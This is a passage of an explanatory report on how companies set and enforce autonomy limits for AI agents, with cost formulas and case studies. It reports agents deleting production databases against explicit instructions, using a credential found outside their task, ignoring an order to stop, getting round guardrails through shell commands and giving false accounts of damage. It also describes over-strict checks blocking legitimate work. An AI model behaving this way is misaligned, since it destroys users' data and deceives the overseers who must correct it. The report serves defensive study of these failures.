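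A company can move an ExxonMobil agent up or down a level, but the framework doesn't specify what evidence should trigger the move. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a procedure for such moves and applies it to each skill separately. The agent first watches people work, then writes drafts that stay in a sandbox, then prepares actions for a person to approve, and eventually works alone under monitoring.

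To move up after the drafting stage, the agent needs a low rate of corrections by its reviewers, and that rate must be lower than it was three review periods earlier. If the company has a reliable automatic measure of quality, the agent must pass that too. A person must also authorise the promotion. The system demotes the agent without a human decision when corrections rise past a set rate or the work becomes too unfamiliar.

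A strict reading of the requirement to keep improving would deny promotion to an agent that needed no corrections three periods ago, because it can't improve on that record. Weber and Taneja, who work for a company called Pheo, used a model to judge the quality of answers to 40 to 60 prompts in each part of a small pilot. They didn't test whether the promotions and demotions happened at the right times.

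### When a review pays for itself

None of these scales gives a dollar figure at which the agent should ask. A company can work one out from four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the action is wrong
- *L*, the loss if it is
- *d*, the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action
- *c*, the cost of the review, including the delay

Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the company pays c and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on the mistakes the reviewer misses. The review is therefore worth having when:

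p × L × d > c

The left side is the average loss a review prevents. Dividing both sides by p × d shows that the agent should ask when the possible loss is greater than c / (p × d). The table shows this threshold for a review costing $5. The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that testers caught in Anthropic's experiment.

| Chance that the action is wrong | Reviewer catches 80% | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
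|---|---|---|
| 1% | $625 | about $3,700 |
| 0.1% | $6,250 | about $37,000 |

Reviewers also refuse some harmless actions. If this reviewer refused 5% of them and each refusal cost $20, a review would cost about $1 more on average, and the $625 threshold would rise to about $750.

The loss has to include harm to other people. If the agent sends a customer's records to a stranger, the shop might spend $50 on an apology while the customer suffers $5,000 in harm. If the agent has a 1% chance of making this error and a review catches 80% of such errors, the review prevents $40 of expected harm to the customer but saves the shop only 40 cents in expected costs, so a shop that counted only its own costs would skip it.

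Human reviewers tire, so the company has to measure d, the share of wrong actions they catch, at the volume of cases it plans to send them. An automatic reviewer doesn't tire and costs far less. If each check costs 10 cents and the chance of error is 1%, a model that catches 83% of wrong actions is worth using when a wrong action would lose the company more than about $12. A model that catches only 19% is worth using above about $53. Neither figure includes the cost of false blocks.

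### When the reviewer is weak

Under the formula, a worse reviewer should see fewer cases. With a reviewer who catches 13.6%, a possible loss of $3,000 falls below the threshold, so the review isn't worth its cost. But the formula only compares reviewing the action with letting it through unreviewed, and doesn't show that either is acceptable.

Suppose each such action is worth $20 to the company before any losses from mistakes, and 1% of the actions would cause a $3,000 loss. The company could allow them all, refuse them all, or hold each one for a day so that staff can cancel it. Assume the delay costs $2 per action and reduces the average loss from a mistake to $300.

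| Choice | Average result per action |
|---|---|
| Let it through | −$10 |
| Send it to a reviewer who catches 13.6% | −$11 |
| Send it to a reviewer who catches 80% | +$9 |
| Block it | $0 |
| Hold it for a day, then let it through | +$15 |

With the weak reviewer, blocking the action is better than either reviewing it or letting it through. Making the action reversible is better still, even if the company could hire the good reviewer.

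A review can also be worth its cost and still leave too much risk. In the refund shop, a staff review that catches 13.6% of the large errors costs $90 a day and prevents about $272 in losses, but the shop still loses money. If staff worked out those 30 refunds themselves instead of approving the agent's figures, the shop would give up about $66 a day in savings but would make about $1,730 a day overall, provided staff didn't make the same mistakes.

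### Three hundred correct cases

The formula requires an estimate of how often the agent is wrong. If an agent were wrong in 1% of cases, the chance of it getting 300 in a row right would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After checking 300 cases and finding no errors, a company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. For other rates, the number of error-free cases needed is about 3 divided by the rate, which is 3,000 cases for 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%. If the company finds one error, it needs about 470 cases instead of 300 to show that the rate is below 1%.

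This gives the company a principled way to widen a limit. With 3,000 correct cases instead of 300, it can use the second row of the threshold table, and a reviewer who catches 80% no longer needs to see anything below $6,250. But the cases have to resemble the new work. Three thousand correct $40 refunds are poor evidence about a $5,000 refund to a hotel, because the customers are different and the orders are more complicated. The company could raise the cap in steps, say from $500 to $750, and start a separate count for refunds in the new range.

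Somebody also has to check the cases properly. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors may report 300 clean cases because he missed the errors in them. That record shows only that the rate of detected errors is below 1%, so the true rate could be above 7%. The company would need about 2,200 cases with no detected errors to show that the true rate is below 1%. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped looking, and they recommend occasionally planting known errors. Comparing each refund with the order record would provide better evidence than counting approvals.

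An impatient company can also weaken the evidence by repeating trials until the agent passes. An agent with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-case trial, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The company should decide in advance how many trials to allow, and should include the failures in the record.

When errors are rare, building a track record can cost more than it is worth. Checking 30,000 refunds at $3 each would cost the shop $90,000, while a cap on refunds limits losses from the first day. Other tasks happen too rarely to build a record quickly. A purchasing agent that places five orders a day needs 60 working days to reach 300 orders, and the model's vendor may have replaced it by then. In such cases the company has to rely on hard limits and reversible actions, because the agent may never build a record that justifies more freedom.

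### What resets the count

An agent's track record applies to the version of the agent that earned it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) lists changes that may make old evidence irrelevant, including a new model, prompt, tool or memory. The agent's surroundings can also change. A trading agent that did well in calm markets may have no useful record for a crash, even if its software is unchanged.

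A new model should normally reset the count to zero, because it may make different mistakes. The company can rebuild part of the record quickly by running the new model on old cases with known answers. This is imperfect, since the new model might ask the customer questions that the old case doesn't answer. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt hardly justifies another 300 cases, but even a small change to the wording of a refund rule might. Someone has to decide in advance which changes reset the count, because people who want the new version running will tend to conclude that their change doesn't.

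*Soei* (2026) proposes levels of this kind for coding agents. An agent may edit files without approval at each step only if every claim about its work is either verified or openly marked as unverified. At the highest level, it may merge and deploy code without supervision. The system automatically demotes it if its results worsen, for example after a model upgrade.

Tightening a limit doesn't by itself stop actions that were approved under the old one and are still waiting to run. In Shajari's example, an order joins a queue shortly before new evidence leads the system to reduce the agent's trading limit, even though nobody has changed the policy. His system gives each change in the agent's authority a new number, and every approval carries the number in force when it was issued. The program that places orders rejects any order whose approval has an old number. In the shop, the same check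 would stop a $450 refund that was approved before the cap fell to $100. Shajari tested the system only with simulated trading.

Widening a limit should require more evidence than narrowing one. If the shop wrongly lowers its cap to $100, staff handle some extra refunds for a few days, but if it wrongly raises the cap to $5,000, it may not find out until the money has gone. An agent with an acceptable error rate of 0.5% will still make about five mistakes in 1,000 refunds, and it would rarely be allowed to work if each one triggered automatic demotion. Weber and Taneja therefore base demotion on the error rate. A single privacy breach should be enough to trigger it, however, because no breaches are tolerable.

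### Who is accountable

According to IMDA, the organisation that deploys an agent and the people who oversee it remain accountable for what it does. IMDA suggests dividing the work among four groups. Senior leaders decide what the company may use agents for and which data the agents may see. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Security staff set minimum protections and try to break them. Users follow the rules and report faults.

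The more freedom an agent has, the less fair it is to blame its user for mistakes. On ExxonMobil's scale, a user at level 1 can correct a mistake immediately. By level 4, nobody supervises the steps, so Zheng and colleagues expect most failures to come from bad design or badly specified limits. At level 5, they attribute failures to the organisation's policies and governance. If a company lets an agent issue 970 refunds a day on its own, it can't reasonably hold a supervisor responsible for one that goes wrong, and whoever set the cap should answer for it instead.

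Someone who will bear the consequences should help decide whether to loosen a limit. In the shop, the refunds manager could present the record and ask for a higher cap, but the finance director should approve it, because the manager benefits from faster refunds while the whole company bears the losses. Any employee on duty should be able to lower the cap. IMDA adds that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Otherwise, a clerk who may approve payments of up to $200 could have the agent pay $2,000.

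When a company gets an agent or its tools from a supplier, IMDA recommends that the contract cover security, performance and data protection. If the supplier doesn't provide enough control, such as keys with limited access or a log of tool calls, the company should restrict the agent's work or find another supplier.

### What the official texts ask for

Singapore's framework, published in January 2026, is guidance for companies and gives no numerical thresholds. It advises human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice the normal length. It also recommends regularly auditing whether human oversight works and introducing agents gradually, for instance by starting with trained users or lower-risk internal systems. Its advice to keep approval requests short may need qualification, because Hossain and colleagues found that people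 approved fewer unsafe actions when the request gave them more information. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA revised the framework on 20 May and added case studies from companies using it.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Under the 2023 version, organisations should document who is responsible for each system and have a way to switch it off. That version predates the widespread use of agents, and in early 2026 NIST began a separate initiative on standards for them. ExxonMobil's experience shows why companies might want more detailed guidance. Zheng and colleagues say the company based its AI governance on NIST's framework and had run it for two years, with risk questionnaires and trained advisers. This governance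 worked well for earlier kinds of AI, but the company had no definition of an agent and no method for deciding how much autonomy to allow.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is binding, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. It probably wouldn't cover the refund agent. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Oversight has to suit the system's risk and autonomy, and the article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action.

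An EU amending law that took effect in July 2026 gave companies longer to comply with the Act's high-risk duties. The deadline moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

### How many companies do this

Surveys suggest most companies still give agents little freedom. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports on a study of 500 large organisations by the IT company Infosys and the research firm HfS. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rule-based tasks, and 16% had deployed agents across the whole organisation. Only 16% said their security systems could readily handle threats specific to agents, and 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

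Infosys and HfS conclude that a lack of containment holds companies back more than the limits of what agents can do. If so, better guardrails would lead companies to delegate more, which would support the strong claim for guardrails. But the figures fit other explanations equally well. Companies may choose simple tasks because agents fail at harder ones, or because the harder ones wouldn't save much money. Infosys also sells services to companies adopting AI.

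In the Deloitte survey mentioned earlier, 21% of respondents described their own governance of agents as mature. A company might use that word for a long policy document that no software enforces. To learn how many companies govern agents in the way this section describes, researchers would have to ask what an agent may do without approval, who can change that limit and when someone last lowered it.

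### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers think certain levels of autonomy should be off limits, however good the agent's record. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow as users hand over control. A wrong choice of tool may spoil one step, but an agent that works through many steps can build on the error, and one without limits may do something nobody wanted. Misplaced trust makes these risks worse. If a stranger hijacks an agent with access to private messages, the stolen information can damage the user's reputation or help the attacker find new victims.

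They accept that autonomy has benefits, such as letting people get more done with less guidance. They also consider whether an agent's freedom might have value of its own to weigh against the risks, but find little philosophical support for this, since AI systems aren't known to have beliefs or desires. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position.

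Their evidence comes from sorting published claims about agents' benefits and risks, so it doesn't measure how much harm each level of autonomy causes. Even if risk rises with autonomy, the benefits may rise faster for some tasks. An agent that issues $40 refunds on its own is riskier than one that only suggests them, but the shop may reasonably accept a few wrong refunds to save $2,200 a day. Feng and colleagues allow for this trade-off by matching the level of autonomy to the task.

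A harder problem for the semi-autonomous alternative is that human control may be weaker than it looks. Mitchell and Ghosh themselves argued in their 2026 paper on approvals that agents wear down the people who supervise them, so keeping someone in the loop isn't enough to make a system meaningfully semi-autonomous. This is a reason to improve the controls, but it doesn't make full autonomy any safer.

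Much depends on what "fully autonomous" means. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale on which a fully autonomous system performs all tasks without oversight, and notes that no such agents operate yet. Mitchell and colleagues' scale applies the label to any agent that creates and runs new code, which would include coding agents that companies already use every day. Their argument uses a narrower definition, which requires that the agent be able to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent in a sandbox doesn't meet this definition as long as it can't escape the sandbox.

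Under the narrower definition, supporters of guardrails can agree with them, because a guardrail is a constraint set in advance. Weber and Taneja don't let an agent promote itself, and Shajari keeps its authority below a ceiling set by the person or company in charge. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, has a broader objection. Business Standard quotes him calling it a "really bad idea" to let systems carry out plans written by language models, because the models' output is unpredictable. His objection applies even to the refund agent with a cap, though the cap limits how much an unpredictable plan can cost.

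## What has happened when limits were too loose?

A company may learn that it gave an agent too much freedom only when something goes wrong. Many of the publicly reported accidents involve coding agents, which work directly on files and servers and can delete them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of such agents misusing files. The title refers to "YOLO mode", short for "you only live once", a nickname for letting an agent run without asking for permission.

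### What went wrong in 290 reports

The 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158, an agent had done confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a flaw without showing that it had hurt anyone. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They read 100 reports to define their categories, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels by hand.

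Among the harmful cases and attacks with a known outcome, 40% caused a loss that nobody could fully undo, and another 29% took a lot of work to repair. Users also couldn't count on the agent to tell them about the damage. Where a report described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%.

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
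| The model took a wrong action | 130 | Told to delete only the files it had created, it deleted all the project's code |
| The model didn't follow an instruction | 56 | It acknowledged a rule, then skipped it |
| The model followed planted instructions | 21 | Text on a web page led it to leak a password |
| A guardrail failed | 147 | It used a different command to read a file it wasn't allowed to open |
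| The user had switched to automatic approval | 80 | The user had chosen "allow always" |
| The approval prompt was uninformative | 31 | The prompt showed a script too long to follow |

One report can involve several causes. Zhong and colleagues found that the model was at fault in 168 reports and the harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls, in 218. These counts add up to 386, so at least 96 reports involved both.

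The guardrail failures show that a limit enforced by software can still leave a user's file unprotected if it applies only to a particular tool or word. In 77 reports, the agent got round a limit through the shell, a tool that runs text commands. For example, a harness might stop the agent's file-reading tool from opening a password file, but a shell command could still print it. Many harnesses also check the text of each command, but this check failed in 52 reports. Blocking `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't help if the agent can delete them with a line of Python.

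Sandboxes contributed to 41 reports, sometimes because they were too strict. They blocked legitimate work such as running tests, so many harnesses offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. The block then becomes a warning that the user can dismiss. According to Zhong and colleagues, repeated offers lead people to turn the sandbox off altogether.

Even careful users had trouble with the permission prompts. In one example, OpenAI's Codex asked permission to run a long script that replaced one word in a file. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`. Accepting that offer would have approved far more than the one change, because `sed -i` can edit any file the user can edit.

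In 28 reports, the harness also dropped the user's rule when it shortened a long conversation to make room. A better model wouldn't have prevented this, because the rule was no longer in the text it received.

The study can't show how many accidents approval prevents, because someone who refuses a dangerous command usually has no accident to report. It also doesn't count the sessions in which automatic approval did no harm. The 80 reports with automatic approval are therefore not enough to conclude that people should go back to approving every action.

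The totals are limited by how the researchers found their cases. They took 205 of the 290 reports from GitHub, a site where users tell developers about faults in their software. People are more likely to post there about a broken sandbox than about their own carelessness, so the totals may overstate the harness's share of the blame and understate the user's. The researchers also left out destruction that users had asked for, which skews the totals the same way. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, more than any other product, but it may simply have more users or a more active site for reporting problems. With millions of people using coding agents, a company can't use 290 reports to estimate how likely an accident is, but they are much better evidence of how accidents happen.

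### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, which sells tools for writing software with AI. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change, and had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", as SFist (2025) reported. The agent deleted his production database, which held the live data.

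It then told him that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, according to Fortune (2025), and LatestLY reproduces a post in which he said the rollback had worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered him a refund. As far as the published accounts show, Lemkin lost time and had a bad scare but did not permanently lose any data.

The freeze and the order to show changes first were both instructions, and the agent could reach the live database while doing development work. Once it ignored the instructions, nothing else prevented the deletion. Masad said Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones to prevent this kind of deletion "categorically". He also announced better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Tom's Hardware understood him to mean that a code freeze would now be binding too.

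Separating the databases would have stopped this deletion. The planning mode would have stopped it too, but only while Lemkin had it switched on. The agent's mistaken claim about the rollback could have made the loss worse, because a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed. After an accident, staff should check the backups themselves instead of relying on the agent that caused it.

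### PocketOS and the token in the wrong file

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the system meant for tests, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at the cloud provider Railway. The volume held PocketOS's production database. The agent's written instructions prohibited running destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked.

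The agent needed an API token, a password that programs use, to delete the volume. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. In a passage quoted by The Daily WTF, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains and had no idea it could also delete volumes. Railway does offer narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious which one to pick.

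The token gave the agent access, but the deletion was so damaging because Railway's API carried it out immediately. People who deleted a volume on Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds. Requests sent through the API, which agents use, had no such delay.

PocketOS also seemed to have lost its backups. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane reported that the deletion also erased the volume's backups, and that his most recent usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab says instead that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the dashboard. Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case it loses a data centre. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, by 27 April.

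Crane's post describes 30 hours of disruption to a business whose customers depend on it to operate. The disruption was serious, but the company might also have lost three months of records if Railway had not kept a copy that the agent couldn't delete.

A narrower token would have helped, though choosing the right one is harder than it sounds. Railway's tokens can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited to a single environment, such as staging. A staging token could not have touched the live database. But if PocketOS needed to manage domains on its live site, a token for the live environment might still have been able to delete the disk. PocketOS would then have needed a token limited by action as well as by environment, like the Stripe keys that can allow refunds but forbid payouts.

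The 48-hour delay would have made the loss reversible whichever token the agent found. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the API now has the same delay as the dashboard. Another customer had already lost a volume on 13 April because the API lacked this delay. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee confirmed that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and pointed out that this was documented.

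Railway also sells a feature called Guardrails, which lets administrators forbid certain actions across a workspace. When Abdelwahab wrote, it had two policies, one restricting public web domains and the other restricting a kind of public network connection. Neither covered deletion, so a customer who had turned on both could still have lost the database.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server instead, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because the fixed set of tools only limits what an agent can do through that server. The PocketOS agent did its damage by finding a token and taking another route.

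### Kiro and the outages at Amazon

In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services service stopped working after engineers used Kiro, the company's own coding agent, on a live system. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* relays a Financial Times report, based on people familiar with the matter, that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage reportedly lasted 13 hours.

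Amazon disputed the story. It said the disruption was brief and affected one service in one of 39 regions: Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. It said no customer had contacted it about the problem. It attributed the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a wrong set of permissions), and not to AI. Amazon's statement doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment.

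Amazon also rejected as "entirely false" the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS. According to The Decoder, Amazon said that the other incident did not affect any AWS service that customers use. Because so little about that incident is agreed, only the December outage is useful as evidence here.

The two sides agree more than their argument suggests. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". If so, Amazon's limit was too loose. IMDA advises users not to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, but this would not have prevented the incident, because the engineer already had too much. Giving Kiro a separate role without permission to delete a live environment would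 have prevented it.

Amazon says it added "numerous safeguards", including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. A second engineer might notice that a role grants too much access, but only if they look carefully.

In March 2026, Amazon's online shop had a run of outages. One lasted nearly six hours and left customers unable to pay or see prices. Another, on 2 March, showed the wrong delivery times and reportedly lost Amazon 120,000 orders, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. These losses can't simply be attributed to AI, because Amazon says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In the outage that involved the tool, an engineer followed bad advice that it had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

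The company needed a check on the engineer's change, such as a staged release. Limits on the tool's actions would not have helped, because the tool only gave advice.

The aftermath is also disputed. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports a briefing note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. Fortune (2026) adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of the note and that someone had removed a reference to AI before the meeting.

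NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, instead describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon that covers 335 critical systems and requires engineers to get two reviews before releasing a change. If those reviews apply whether or not the engineer used AI, Amazon could have tightened its approvals without adding a rule about AI. Such a rule would also be hard to enforce, because an engineer who took advice from an AI tool might write every line by hand.

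### An inbox and a rule to ask first

The final case involves personal email, but companies give agents the same kind of access. Yan writes that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting" and connected it to her real inbox. The agent began deleting messages and did not stop when she told it to. Yan reports the incident secondhand and does not say how many messages were lost.

Neither the order to stop nor the order to ask first could force the agent to comply, because both were only text given to the model. A reliable stop has to act outside the model, for example by cancelling the agent's access to the mailbox. The researcher could also have let the agent move messages to a trash folder but not delete them permanently. A cap of, say, 20 deletions without approval would have kept the loss small even if she had been away from her desk.

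### The limits that were missing

| Case | What the agent could do | What failed to stop it | Known cost | Limit that would have stopped or contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Change live data during development work | Two instructions | Lost time; data recovered | Separate databases |
| PocketOS | Delete any volume the token covered | Written ban on destructive commands | About 30 hours of disruption; data recovered | A token limited to domains, or a delay on deletion |
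| Kiro | Change a live environment with an engineer's permissions | A role broader than intended | One AWS service interrupted, for 13 hours or "briefly" | A role that can't delete live environments |
| Inbox | Delete real email | "Confirm before acting", then an order to stop | Unknown number of messages | Trash folder only, or a cap on deletions |

In all four cases, the agent had more access than its task required. Least privilege would have prevented or greatly reduced the damage, but companies have to apply it to every credential the agent can find, including those they didn't intend to share. PocketOS, for example, hadn't meant to give its agent the token. Companies can search their files for forgotten tokens and run the agent in a sandbox that contains none of them.

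Three of the cases relied on instructions, although the rules were simple enough to write into software as hard limits. A program can recognise a request to delete a live database far more easily than it can judge whether a supplier ranking is fair.

A cap on totals, which the refund shop badly needs, would have helped only with the inbox. The PocketOS agent needed only one request to delete everything, so a cap on the number of requests would not have stopped it. For deletions, the size of a single action matters more. For example, Railway could refuse to delete a volume until someone disconnects it from any running service.

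A fast human response wouldn't have saved PocketOS either. Information Age's headline was "Gone in 9 seconds", which is roughly how long anyone had to react. An emergency stop is useful for a series of small actions, such as the email deletions, but a single large action needs a limit beforehand or a way to undo it afterwards.

Recovery also depended on where the backups were. A backup that the agent's credentials can delete protects against a failed disk but not against the agent. The safest copy is one those credentials can't reach, and PocketOS had one only because Railway kept it. A company should also practise restoring its backups, because both Lemkin and Crane believed for a while that their data was gone when it wasn't.

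### Holding changes until someone accepts them

The most reusable fix in these cases is a delay that keeps a deletion reversible. Zhong and colleagues built such a delay into YoloFS, a filesystem for a developer's computer that sits between the agent and the real files. The agent works as usual, but its changes go to a separate area until the user accepts them, and the agent can't accept them itself. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files have changed, much as Caper reports observed effects, and lets it return to an earlier state.

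Once an agent has read a secret, a delay can't undo that, so YoloFS requires permission before the agent opens sensitive files. The permission applies to the file rather than the command. Because every command has to go through the filesystem, the agent can't avoid the check by using a different command to reach the same file.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks that required the agent to run an ordinary command, such as one that tidies up code, that also destroyed files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks but accepted the changes as normal in the other 3. For example, one script copied a project's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be part of publishing the software.

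Zhong and colleagues count those three as protected because the user could still reject the changes. But the user would have to notice them in a list, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when a prompt displayed them. The test projects were also only 10 to 41 lines long. In a real project, a harmful deletion might appear among hundreds of legitimate changes.

On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed the user about 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, mainly because it no longer had to ask about changes inside the project. Codex, with its sandbox, also averaged 0.4. The developers of YoloFS designed and ran these tests, but the result makes sense because an agent has less reason to ask about a change the user can undo.

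### Was the model or the user at fault?

After each accident, someone argued that the limits weren't the real problem. When critics on social media said that PocketOS had given its agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age.

Critics who blame PocketOS have a point. It stored a powerful token where its agent could read it and had no recent backup of its own, and Railway's documentation described how deletion worked. But PocketOS's mistakes were all failures to set limits, so blaming the user doesn't make limits less important. The same applies to Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage, because a misconfigured role is both a human mistake and a limit that was too loose.

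Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. But an agent may take many more actions in a day than an engineer, so even with the same error rate it could make more mistakes. An engineer with too much access may go years without using it by accident, while an agent could do so sooner. Abdelwahab adds that a person usually knows that "production" means a running business, while an agent may treat it as just another label.

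The model was also at fault at Replit and PocketOS, where it broke clear instructions. Better models should do so less often. To estimate how much they would help, suppose a company gives an agent 20,000 tasks a year, and in one task out of 10,000 the agent deletes a live database, which costs the company $500,000. The company could switch to a model that makes this mistake a tenth as often. It could also add a 48-hour delay, which lets staff restore the data in 90% of cases for $2,000 each time.

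| Arrangement | Deletions a year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, no delay | 2 | $1,000,000 |
| Better model, no delay | 0.2 | $100,000 |
| Current model with delay | 2 | $103,600 |
| Better model with delay | 0.2 | $10,360 |

In this example, the delay helps almost as much as a model ten times more reliable would, and the two work well together. The company can also add the delay this week, but has to wait for somebody else to build the better model. The calculation assumes that staff notice the loss within 48 hours. They would if the website went down, but perhaps not if the agent deleted an archive that nobody opens until the end of the tax year.

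A company has to choose among many possible limits before an accident shows which one it needed, and each limit adds expense or inconvenience even when nothing goes wrong. The two-day delay in deleting data costs little, since the provider only has to store the data for longer, although a customer who wants personal records erased at once may object. Having a second engineer review every use of a production system costs far more.

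Who can add the limit most easily matters more than who is to blame. PocketOS could have found and deleted one token, but Railway's change to its API protected all its customers, including those who will never read the documentation.

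## What goes wrong when limits are too tight?

A company that reads about deleted databases may tighten all its limits, which can also cost it money. Suppose the refund shop lowers the cap on unattended refunds from $500 to $100, and 30% of its 1,000 daily refunds are over $100. Staff now review 300 refunds a day instead of 30, which costs $900 instead of $90. With the $500 cap, the shop made $1,710 a day if reviewers caught every large error. With the $100 cap, it makes at most $1,300 a day, even if the agent's ordinary errors disappear too.

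The shop may not have enough reviewers. If 300 refunds a day need review and the reviewers can handle only 100, the queue grows by 200 customers a day, and some of them will give up. A supervisor who wants to clear the queue might lend the agent her own login, which has no cap.

An overly tight limit can block useful work, delay the rest, and push people into workarounds that leave the system less safe than a looser limit would.

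### Eighteen legitimate actions out of 50

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested a system of checks that an agent's actions must pass before they run. Written rules settle the clear cases. The system compares other actions with a list of known attack patterns and runs them through a classifier, a small model that labels text "attack" or "safe". A larger language model judges many of the doubtful ones. To see what would happen if an attacker already controlled the agent, Fokou left the agent out and sent 280 attacks and 50 legitimate actions directly to the checks. The legitimate actions included installing software, building a program and sending email.

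| Setting | Attacks blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Strictest | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 |

At the strictest setting, the classifier evaluates every kind of action. By default, the language model evaluates seven of those kinds instead, including writing files, deleting files and sending email.

The classifier caused 14 of the 18 false blocks. Fokou had trained it on about 16,000 samples from a public collection of prompt injections, and it classified new samples of the same kind with 98.8% accuracy. But emails and files contain a different kind of text, and the classifier labelled harmless ones as attacks with a confidence of 1.00. That is the maximum, so requiring more confidence before a block would hardly have helped. Buyers should ask what data a supplier used to measure an advertised accuracy figure.

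The language model caused the other four blocks. Fokou gives it the proposed action without the conversation, so an attacker has fewer ways to mislead it, but the action alone sometimes doesn't show what a command is for. He says these four blocks might not recur in another run and don't result from the stricter setting. Without them, the strict setting blocked 14 of 50, or 28%.

Fifty actions are too few for a precise estimate. Eighteen blocks in 50 are consistent with a true rate of about 24% to 50%, and zero blocks in 50 are consistent with a rate of up to about 6%. At 6%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would have 60 of them needlessly blocked. Fokou also developed the system he was testing and added rules after early tests exposed gaps, so the attack results partly reflect cases he had already tuned it to catch.

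Most of the false blocks also involved a few kinds of action. The strictest setting might therefore barely affect an agent that only reads files, but prevent an agent that ends every task with an email from finishing most of its tasks.

Attacks are much rarer in ordinary work than in this test. If 10 of 10,000 actions were attacks, the strictest setting would block about 3,600 legitimate actions and stop, on average, 0.1 more attacks than the default. That is roughly 34,000 false blocks for each additional attack stopped.

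### Waiting for the approval board

Many software companies require someone outside the team, often a committee called a change advisory board, to approve changes before release. Researchers have studied this practice for much longer than they have studied agents. For its *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in or near software development. Respondents whose companies required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group.

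DORA found no evidence that this kind of approval was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of releases that damage the service and need repair. It did find support for the idea that slow approval could backfire, because teams then release larger batches of changes less often, and a larger batch contains more that can go wrong.

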